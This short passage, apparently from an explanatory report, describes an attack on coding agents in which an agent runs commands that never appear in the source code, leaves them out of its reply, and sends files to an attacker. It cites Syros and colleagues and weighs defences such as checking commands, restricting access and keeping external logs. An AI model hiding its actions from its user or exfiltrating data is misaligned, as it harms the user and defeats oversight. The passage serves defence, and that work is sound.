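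A coding agent's commands may never appear in the source code, and the agent may leave them out of its reply, as in Syros and colleagues' example. To stop such an attack, someone would have to check each command before it ran or restrict what the agent could access. A log kept outside the agent's control would help investigators afterwards, but by then the agent might already have sent the files to the attacker.
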